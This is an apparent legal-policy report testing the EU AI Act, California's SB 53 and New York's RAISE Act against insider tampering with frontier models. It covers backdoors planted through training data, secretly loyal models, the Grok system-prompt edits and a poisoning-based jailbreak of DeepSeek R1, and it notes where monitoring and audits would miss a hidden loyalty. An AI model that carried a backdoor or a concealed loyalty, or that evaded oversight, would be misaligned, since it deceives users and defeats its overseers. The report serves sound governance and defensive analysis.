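# Do frontier AI laws cover tampering by a developer's own staff? The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

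## What is insider tampering, and which laws might apply to it?

Insider tampering occurs when someone with legitimate access at an AI company secretly changes a model, its training data, its instructions or its safeguards, or orders others to do so. The insider may be a junior engineer or the chief executive. The change may make the model perform worse, slant its answers, or have no effect until a particular situation arises.

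Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have each enacted a law that covers the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. The drafters seem to have been thinking mostly of dangers other than insider tampering. The California legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The examples do not include an employee secretly corrupting the company's own model, though that could well lead to one of them. How far the three laws cover such tampering depends on their wording.

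The definition excludes some similar cases. A hacker who breaks in from outside is not an insider, even with a stolen password, but an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is. People who plant malicious text on the public web, hoping a developer will train on it, are also outsiders. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending models against this sort of attack, describes a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text into public code repositories. After the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, users could get round its safety guardrails. An AI agent that meddled with the training of its successor would also fall outside the definition, because no person would have made or ordered the change. The change must be covert, so a company that openly tunes its model to take a political line is not tampering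 with it.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely source of attacks on a model's integrity, behind nation-states. They are particularly concerned about two groups. Engineers who train models have access to the data and the weights, and their activity attracts little notice. Executives can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The ratings are based on Banerjee and Aarne's judgement rather than a count of incidents.

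### Where a model can be changed

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, the developer runs the model over a great deal of data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target. Training usually has two stages. Pre-training uses enormous quantities of general text, much of it from the public web. Post-training uses smaller collections to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can try to tamper with the web text, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that post-training data is mostly kept inside the company, so an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it. They suspect that developers also vet it less carefully.

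The system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before every conversation, covering the assistant's name, its tone and which subjects need care. Someone with the right permissions can rewrite it in minutes, with immediate effect and without changing the weights. Safeguards include the filters that screen requests and answers, the monitoring that flags suspicious use, and the checks that control who inside the company may change what.

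These differences have legal consequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "model weight" and refer to weights in their provisions on security and incidents. Neither act mentions the system prompt in its operative text. Both mention data only in the definition of a foundation model, which must be trained on "a broad data set". Both also refer to a developer's "controls or monitoring", but in a clause about a model that deceives its developer, and that clause does not mention a person who switches the monitoring off.

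The statutes do not settle whether tampering with training data counts as modifying a model's weights. An engineer who secretly adds bad examples to a dataset never opens the file that holds the weights, but the next training run changes the weights as a result. One can fairly say that she modified the weights indirectly. One can also say that she modified only the data, and that the company modified the weights in a training run it had authorised.

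### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

The crudest kind of tampering is sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Developers have a fair chance of catching it, because they constantly measure performance and save copies of the model throughout training, which makes a sudden drop noticeable.

Built-in bias slants what a model says, for instance in favour of a government or a political party, without changing its abilities. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, since an evaluator can usually expose it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. They concede that people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer, which makes an official finding of bias contentious even when the slant is easy to measure.

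A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger or situation appears. It might then write insecure code or drop its safety rules. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens upon the trigger. Planting one may also take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger models did not need more. Those models are all small by frontier standards, so the result only suggests that the same holds for the largest ones.

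With a secret loyalty, the attacker gives the model a goal and leaves the model to decide how to pursue it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response in advance, while a secretly loyal model has to work out in each new context what would help its principal and whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. Testers may therefore have no trigger to search for. But there are only so many people and bodies to whom someone might plausibly make a model loyal, so testers can check the likeliest candidates one by one, though each check takes substantial resources.

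Researchers disagree about whether secret loyalties exist yet, but much of the disagreement is about definitions. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term, in its sophisticated form, for a model that schemes on its own initiative. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to do this, though that judgement may soon be out of date. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a broader definition, under which a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The paper claims that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties of this kind into openly available models, and that audits of a model's behaviour alone do not detect them. It also mentions a deployed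 frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The broader definition is more useful for reading statutes because it depends on what the developer concealed and does not require proof of what the model was thinking.

### Two events on the public record

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It said the intern had worked on its commercial technology team and disrupted a research project, but had not damaged its commercial products or main large language models. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures greatly exaggerated. The following month, Chinese media reported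 that the company was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

The other example is a pair of incidents involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that claimed Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed it.

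On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible in its statement.

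According to xAI, both edits were insider tampering that produced bias. But that account comes from xAI alone, and both edits concerned matters in which the company's owner had a visible interest. The first protected his reputation, and the second took up a subject he had often posted about. If a senior figure had asked for either change, it would be a legally different kind of tampering, because the person entitled to authorise changes to the prompt would have wanted it. Nothing public shows that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to test the laws against both insiders who act without authorisation and insiders who can authorise changes themselves.

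### Three test cases

This report applies each law to the same three cases. Each case takes place at a developer large enough for all three laws to cover it. The company is headquartered in California and offers its model in New York and the EU. It trained the model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

In the lone-engineer case, an engineer on the post-training team has permission to edit training data. Before the model's release, and without telling anyone, she adds data that plants a backdoor. When the model detects that it is writing software for one customer, it leaves a security flaw in the code. Some weeks after the company releases the model, a colleague notices the pattern, traces it to her data and tells his manager. Nobody has yet exploited the flaw, and no one has lost money or come to harm.

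The prompt-edit case is the Grok incident of May 2025, as xAI described it. One employee evades the review process and rewrites the system prompt of a live product. Many users see the results, and the company discovers the edit within about a day and reverses it. The model's weights do not change. None of the three laws applied to xAI at the time, so the question is how they would treat the same edit now, at a company above their thresholds.

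In the executive case, a chief executive tells a small team to train the model to favour his personal interests whenever it can do so unnoticed. He keeps this from the board, the rest of the staff, outside testers, customers and regulators. The company publishes its usual safety documents, none of which mentions the loyalty. It sells the model and uses it for its own research. No identifiable victim has come forward. This case is difficult because the chief executive, who gave the order, normally decides what counts as authorised.

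### The three laws

| Law | Who is covered | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Enforcer | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties for systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 operations, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk | None | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
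| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones only | More than 10^26 operations | Large developer: more than $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates | California Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | New York Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

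The EU AI Act binds a "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere. The threshold for a systemic-risk model is a tenth of the American figure and does not depend on revenue, and the Commission can also designate models below it. A fairly small company can therefore be subject to the EU's heavier duties but to neither state law. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most developers are expected to show compliance by following the Code, a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

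SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It counts all the computing that goes into a model, including the original training run, fine-tuning and other later changes, so a developer that builds on an older model must also count the computing used to train that model. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

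New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment brought in California's compute and revenue thresholds. The official text of the amending bill, from the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one, much of it word for word the same as SB 53. New York also added an office within the Department of Financial Services that receives reports and can write further rules. New York might therefore be able to close a loophole in the statute by regulation, while California would more likely need a new act.

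Federal law could still override both state laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where it is "preempted by federal law", but at the start of December 2026 no federal statute did this. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House told Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. Neither repeals the state laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Those areas cover most of what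 SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of what the two state laws demand depends on one defined term. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

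- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as loss of property. New York's definition is the same.

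The prompt-edit case falls far short of this threshold, because offensive and irrelevant posts about South Africa do not injure 50 people in one incident.

The lone-engineer case is a closer call than it looks. If the customer is a bank or an electricity grid, a flaw in its software could easily cost more than a billion dollars. The harder requirement to meet is that the model must do one of the things the act lists. Leaving a hole in some code gives no help with a weapon, and it is hard to call it a cyberattack without human oversight when a person would later have to exploit the hole. The remaining possibility is evading control, but the act does not define "evading". In the everyday sense, a model that follows a hidden instruction has evaded the control of both its developer and its user. But the word also suggests a model that breaks free of its training, and this one is doing exactly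 what it was trained to do.

The definition fits the executive case badly. A secret loyalty that biases advice, hiring or political argument across millions of conversations could do grave damage to a country without any single incident that kills people or destroys property. It is also unclear whose control the model evades, since the chief executive speaks for the developer and the model is doing what he wants. The words "or user" could resolve this, because customers do not control what the model does on his behalf. The argument that the definition applies grows stronger as models act with less supervision. If a secretly loyal model could break into a rival's systems on its own initiative, the risk would clearly count as one of unsupervised cyberattack, provided the likely damage was large enough.

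## Does the EU AI Act require developers to protect models from their own staff?

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). The binding text does not mention employees or tampering, and the article does not define an adequate level or specify whom the provider must guard against.

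Security specialists usually understand cybersecurity to include integrity, which means that nobody alters data or software without authority. By that definition, a provider whose staff can easily plant a backdoor has not protected its model adequately. The Act's wording does not limit the duty to outside attacks. If one person can secretly change a model that the public relies on, the company's controls have a gap, even if that person was authorized to use the system. A provider might still argue that an engineer has not defeated any security if she uses her own login to edit files she is allowed to edit.

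The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide interpretation but impose no duties, are mostly about theft and intrusion. Recital 115, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists accidental leakage of a model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. Circumvention of safety measures, the closest of these to insider tampering, could describe an employee who switches off a filter, although the drafters may have been thinking of users who trick a model into breaking its rules. The recital also suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The reference to data sets supports the view that poisoned training data is a cybersecurity matter, but companies also secure their data sets to stop competitors copying them.

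Article 55(1)(b) adds a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Tampering could be a source of risk during development, but the duty covers only systemic risks. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A backdoor that harms one customer may not meet that definition.

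### Article 15(5) and poisoned data

Another part of the Act, Article 15(5), explicitly addresses tampering. It requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training data, and model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component. But it applies only to high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. A general-purpose model does not become a high-risk system just because it is powerful.

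The article also does not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

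Even after those dates, the duty will often fall on a company that can do little about the problem. A firm that builds recruitment software on top of a frontier model, for example, must guard against a poisoned model but cannot inspect the data used to train it. The frontier developer can inspect the data, but Article 15(5) does not bind it unless it provides a high-risk system itself. The article's general requirement is also for resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that does not naturally describe a company's own engineers.

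It seems wrong to read Article 55 narrowly just because its rules for systemic-risk models don't mention poisoning. A provider's lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate, since the Act mentions poisoning elsewhere. But Article 55 is short and general because the Act leaves the detail to codes of practice and technical standards. It would also be strange if "adequate" protection for the most capable models were weaker than the protection the Act requires for a program that sorts CVs.

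### The Security Goal

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the details in ten commitments, each divided into measures. The Commission publishes the authoritative version. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website run by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting.

Commitment 6 covers security, and its Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to withstand. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The list of threats follows the word "including", which introduces a minimum under the Code's glossary, so a signatory cannot leave insiders out. The Code defines insider threats broadly, as hostile operations by people or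 AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its examples range from disgruntled employees to senior management.

The Code is much less exact about how capable an insider the company must be able to stop. For outside attackers who do not work for a state, the glossary sets a benchmark of roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the target. The Code sets no equivalent benchmark for insiders. A company that can stop a careless junior employee and one that can stop a determined member of its core training team could both claim to have addressed insider threats, though the second task is far harder.

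Measure 6.2 requires the signatory to implement appropriate security to meet the goal, including the measures in Appendix 4. Each item in the appendix pairs an objective with a default way of achieving it. A signatory may replace the default with another measure that achieves the same objective, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently. The signatory must then justify the change to the AI Office in its Model Report, the safety document it submits for each model. It may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

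### The measures against insiders

Appendix 4 requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access" to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that control access to them. The word "write" extends the requirement beyond theft, since a thief only needs to read the weights. However, the literal wording does not cover an engineer who can edit training data but cannot access the weights, unless she might reasonably be given more access later. Background checks also reveal only what someone did before the check, so they will not identify an employee who develops a grievance or starts taking foreign money two years into the job.

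The appendix also requires training on recognising and reporting insider threats. This is a modest measure, but colleagues are well placed to notice tampering because they work with the same data and know what a normal change looks like.

Limits on access to the weights are more demanding. A signatory must explicitly authorise the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the authorisations at least every six months. It must also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, which restricts what they can do with the weights. The Code's example is a cap on the rate of output, which makes it slow to smuggle out a file as large as a frontier model. Such a cap would not hinder someone who wanted to change the weights in place. Limiting the number of people with direct access is more useful against tampering,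 because fewer people could do it and there would be fewer suspects if someone did.

The last item in Appendix 4.4 deals most directly with insider tampering. Its objective is "reduction of the risk of sabotage to model training and use", and the default method is to check training data for signs of tampering. The objective applies whoever the saboteur is, although the drafters evidently had misbehaving AI systems in mind, since the introduction to the appendix gives sabotage "carried out by models" as an example of an insider threat.

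The Code does not specify how to check the data. A company might compare each dataset with a record of who changed it, or search for odd phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated examples. The check would need to detect even a small number of altered documents. If 250 documents can backdoor a small model, as in the Anthropic research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a reviewer who samples one document in ten thousand is unlikely to see enough of them to notice a pattern. Only Appendix 4.4 makes a check for tampering the default. Elsewhere in the chapter, similar work is optional. Measure 3.1 lists reviews of training data for poisoning or tampering among the ways to gather information about a risk, and Measure 5.1 lists filtering and cleaning data among possible safety mitigations.

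Finally, signatories must test whether their protections against insiders work, through "periodic personnel integrity testing". ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, includes this requirement in its summary of the Code, but neither the summary nor the glossary explains what such a test involves. The term can mean a questionnaire about honesty or a staged opportunity to misbehave. In a staged test, a member of the security team might ask an engineer to approve an unexplained change to a dataset. The staged version fits the Code better, because the stated purpose is to validate the company's security measures and a questionnaire would reveal little about those.

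The appendix omits some familiar defences against alteration. It does not require a second person to approve changes to a model, its data or its system prompt. It also does not require digital signatures on the weights, which would reveal whether someone had altered them since the last approved version, or a change log that engineers cannot edit. It does require software that detects suspicious activity on the company's networks and devices, but this software may not detect an engineer who tampers with data during her normal work.

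### Theft or alteration?

The opening sentence of Commitment 6 helps explain these omissions. Signatories promise enough security to keep systemic risks acceptable where those risks "could arise from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The list does not include alteration. In the lone-engineer case, nobody releases or steals anything, and the engineer's access is authorised. Read literally, the commitment does not cover the risk she creates.

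There is a good case against such a literal reading. One of the chapter's recitals states that signatories should interpret the chapter in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8, uses methods that would work equally well on Commitment 6. It considers the text's ordinary meaning, the surrounding provisions and the purpose, along with general principles of EU law such as *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect. Commitment 6's appendix lists sabotage of training as something to prevent, which would be hard to explain if the commitment were only about theft and intrusion. One can also read "unauthorised access" to include using legitimate access for a purpose the company never authorised, though this stretches the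 phrase.

The Commission's early enforcement has concentrated on theft. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions were above all about how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the subject more broadly as protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks", which could include tampering. Neither account mentions any question about altered models. Virkkunen's remark does not settle the law, but companies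 will probably prioritise theft when deciding where to spend their security budgets.

Many of the detailed measures also apply only to "unreleased model parameters", a term the Code does not define. It probably means weights that the public cannot download. It could instead mean the weights of a model that is not yet on the market, but then much of the protection would end at launch. That would make little sense, because Commitment 6 requires security until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. On the first reading, the weights of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers stay protected throughout the model's life. These measures still do not cover the system prompt or the safety filters, which are not parameters.

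The exemption for weaker models is a more serious gap. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief has no need to steal a model when a better one is free. This makes sense for theft but not for tampering, because a customer who unknowingly uses a backdoored model suffers the same harm whether or not a better model is available elsewhere. Under the glossary, such comparisons concern a single version of a model, so a company's flagship might need protection while its cheaper model, perhaps with more users, did not. The Code does not specify which capabilities to compare or what happens when each model is better at something. Article 55(1)(d) still requires adequate cybersecurity for exempt models, but their providers have no agreed list of what that involves.

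### Who has to follow the Code?

No company has to sign the Code. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for meeting a particular law. *Article 55* grants a presumption of compliance to companies that comply with harmonised standards, whereas the Code's own list of objectives says that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it claims that signatories should enjoy a presumption of compliance.

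Signing has practical advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. In summer 2025, the Commission also promised early signatories some leeway, citing the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as an example of something that might take time. That promise has presumably weakened since. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

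In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains the commitments on insiders, so xAI has accepted the same ones as its main American competitors. Meta was not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats.

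A company such as Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU. It must show that its own methods are adequate and report them to the AI Office. In its FAQ, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office will typically want more detail from them, including about modifications made to a model over its lifetime. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs the Commission's judgement of these alternative approaches. So a company that refuses to sign and does nothing about insiders will have to explain that gap. It could argue openly that Article 55 does not require a particular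 measure, which is harder for a company that has promised to adopt it.

### Must providers assess "concentration of power"?

The Code's rules on assessing risk might cover insider tampering where its security rules do not. Appendix 1.1, as reproduced by Zacherl, mentions "risks from concentration of power" along with risks to democratic processes, economic security and critical infrastructure. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive or a government could plausibly help concentrate power, so it matters how much signatories must do about that risk.

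The Code requires signatories to consider concentration of power, but the obligation is fairly weak. Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must list the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, and "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include concentration of power. After considering it, a signatory can decide that the risk is not systemic and take it no further. Signatories do not have this choice for four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must always treat these as systemic, and must go on to build scenarios, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

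Several of the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 suggest that a company could not honestly rule out secret loyalties as a systemic risk. The harm grows with the number of users, it could be hard to reverse, and a handful of people can cause it. The company's best argument would be that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, since a small, less capable model can also have a hidden slant. That argument works for simple bias but much less well for a model that has to judge, in each situation, how to help its principal without being caught.

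The more practical problem is that the Code does not specify whose power is in question. A company could examine whether its customers might use the model to seize power, or whether a few AI firms will dominate the economy, without ever asking whether its own staff could corrupt the model. Appendix 1.3 lists many possible sources of risk, including poor infrastructure security, discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent, but it does not mention backdoors or hidden loyalties. The list is not exhaustive, so a conscientious company would add them, but others could leave them out on the grounds that they aren't listed.

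Every signatory must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, particularly when people cannot detect the influence. A secretly loyal model that nudged millions of users towards its principal's interests would fit this description. However, the Code requires signatories to define their risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and only permits them to consider its propensities too. A company can therefore measure how persuasive its model is without learning whose interests that persuasion serves. The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which might detect a crude loyalty but would probably miss a well-hidden one.

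### The engineer and the prompt

In the lone-engineer case, the company has obligations before anyone finds the backdoor. If it has signed the Code and the model is not exempt, it should have named insiders as a threat in its Security Goal, trained its staff to recognise insider threats, and checked its training data for tampering or taken an equivalent measure. If it did none of this, it broke its commitments and would struggle to show the AI Office that its cybersecurity was adequate.

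If the company did check the data but missed the engineer's additions, it has probably complied. The objective in Appendix 4.4 is to reduce the risk of sabotage, and a company can reduce a risk without eliminating it. But the quality of the check would matter a great deal, because the glossary defines "appropriate" measures by reference to their purpose and to best practice or better. A token search for a few suspicious words might not be enough. There is no settled best practice for finding backdoors in training data, so the AI Office would have to judge the check with little to compare it against.

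The analysis also depends on who the customer is. A hidden flaw in a national electricity grid's software could enable the kind of attack on critical infrastructure that the Code lists under cyber offence, while a flaw in one small retailer's software could not. But the company must choose its security measures before it can know what an insider will target, so it cannot excuse missing safeguards on the ground that the victim was small. The company must also reassess once the colleague reports what he has found. Measure 4.2 permits it to keep offering a model only while the systemic risks are acceptable, and Measure 1.3 requires it to review its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework, or its adherence to it, is materially undermined.

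The prompt-edit case fits the Code less well. The glossary defines the system prompt, and signatories must include it in their Model Reports, but Appendix 4 contains no measure to protect it. The limits on access apply to parameters, and checking the training data would not reveal a change to the prompt. A regulator would have to rely on the Code's general wording. Rewriting the prompt of a live product is arguably sabotage of a model's "use", which Appendix 4.4 aims to prevent. Measure 6.2 also requires whatever security is appropriate to meet the Security Goal, with the listed measures as a minimum. A compulsory review of prompt changes that no employee could bypass alone would be an inexpensive and obvious way to comply.

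xAI could object that Commitment 6 concerns systemic risks, and that a day of irrelevant posts about South Africa was embarrassing without being systemic. On the facts of May 2025 it would probably be right. Appendix 1.1 does mention hateful, radicalising and false content, so the same kind of edit could cross the line if it were subtler, lasted through an election campaign and reached enough people. The weakness that allowed the edit would be identical in both cases, which is a reason for the AI Office to take an interest in the harmless one.

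The Code does more to detect such an edit than to prevent it. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release, and if they run a product built on it, as xAI does with Grok, they must monitor the model as part of that product. Suggested sources include user feedback and social media. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that this monitoring can include analysis of how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Good monitoring should catch a chatbot that brings up the same political topic in every conversation, but it would be much less likely to catch an instruction that slightly changes the answers to a few questions.

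## Do California and New York require it, and what have developers promised?

The EU AI Act sets a vague security standard, requiring that protection be adequate. California's SB 53 lets each company set its own standard. Section 22757.12(a), as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the use of outside testers. If the developer fails to follow its framework, the Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty.

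Much therefore depends on how a company words its promises. Suppose one developer promises that two people will approve every change to an unreleased model's weights, and another promises "appropriate controls" on staff access. Then an engineer at each company, acting alone, alters a model. The first company has probably broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even if the second had weaker security, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise little.

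Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, says the act sets a very low floor. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers this flexibility arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. That argument is more persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, which are new, than for controls on staff, because banks and software companies have long required a second person to approve sensitive changes.

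One of the ten subjects might cover such practices indirectly. Under it, the developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the industry agreed on practices for protecting models from insiders, each developer would have to describe how its framework incorporated them, but could say it had adopted only some.

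The act also does not prohibit developers from weakening their promises. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop its two-person rule if it published its reasons, although this would not excuse earlier breaches.

The public may not see the details of these promises, because developers can redact a published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. A description of how a company monitors its own engineers is an obvious candidate for redaction, since the engineers can read it too. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who obtained that text could still compare it with what the company did.

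### The clause on model weights

The seventh subject on the list, in section 22757.12(a)(7), is how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This is the closest SB 53 comes to a rule on insider tampering, and it is clearer than the EU's rules in two respects. It covers internal parties, which must include employees, whom Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention. It also covers modification, which the opening sentence of the Code's Commitment 6 leaves out. An engineer who secretly trains an unreleased model further and replaces the approved version with the result has made the kind of unauthorized modification the clause describes.

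A framework that ignored insiders altogether would therefore break the law by omitting a required subject, but one that covered only some insiders might comply. For example, a company could say that it guards against most of its staff but accepts that a few engineers with direct access to the weights could change them unnoticed. That would be an alarming admission, but it would still describe the company's approach. The clause also concerns practices, so a company that carries out every measure it has described does not break the law merely because an insider gets past them.

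The seventh subject does not mention catastrophic risk, though several of the others do. A company might still argue that it need only protect models capable of causing a catastrophe, because the act defines the whole framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That argument is not very convincing, because the third subject already covers mitigations for catastrophic risks, and the seventh would add little if it had the same limit. A company also can't tell in advance what an insider will do with access to the weights.

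The clause does not cover the system prompt because it is not a model weight, which SB 53 defines as a "numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". The clause therefore would not have required the company in the prompt-edit case to describe any protection against the employee's edit.

Many safety filters also fall outside the clause. A filter may be a small AI model with its own weights, but if the developer trained it with less than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model, and its parameters do not count as model weights under the act. An employee could therefore retrain the filter to ignore certain requests without modifying any weight that the clause protects. The clause also does not cover a company's smaller chatbots if their training, including the training of any model they were built on, stayed below the threshold.

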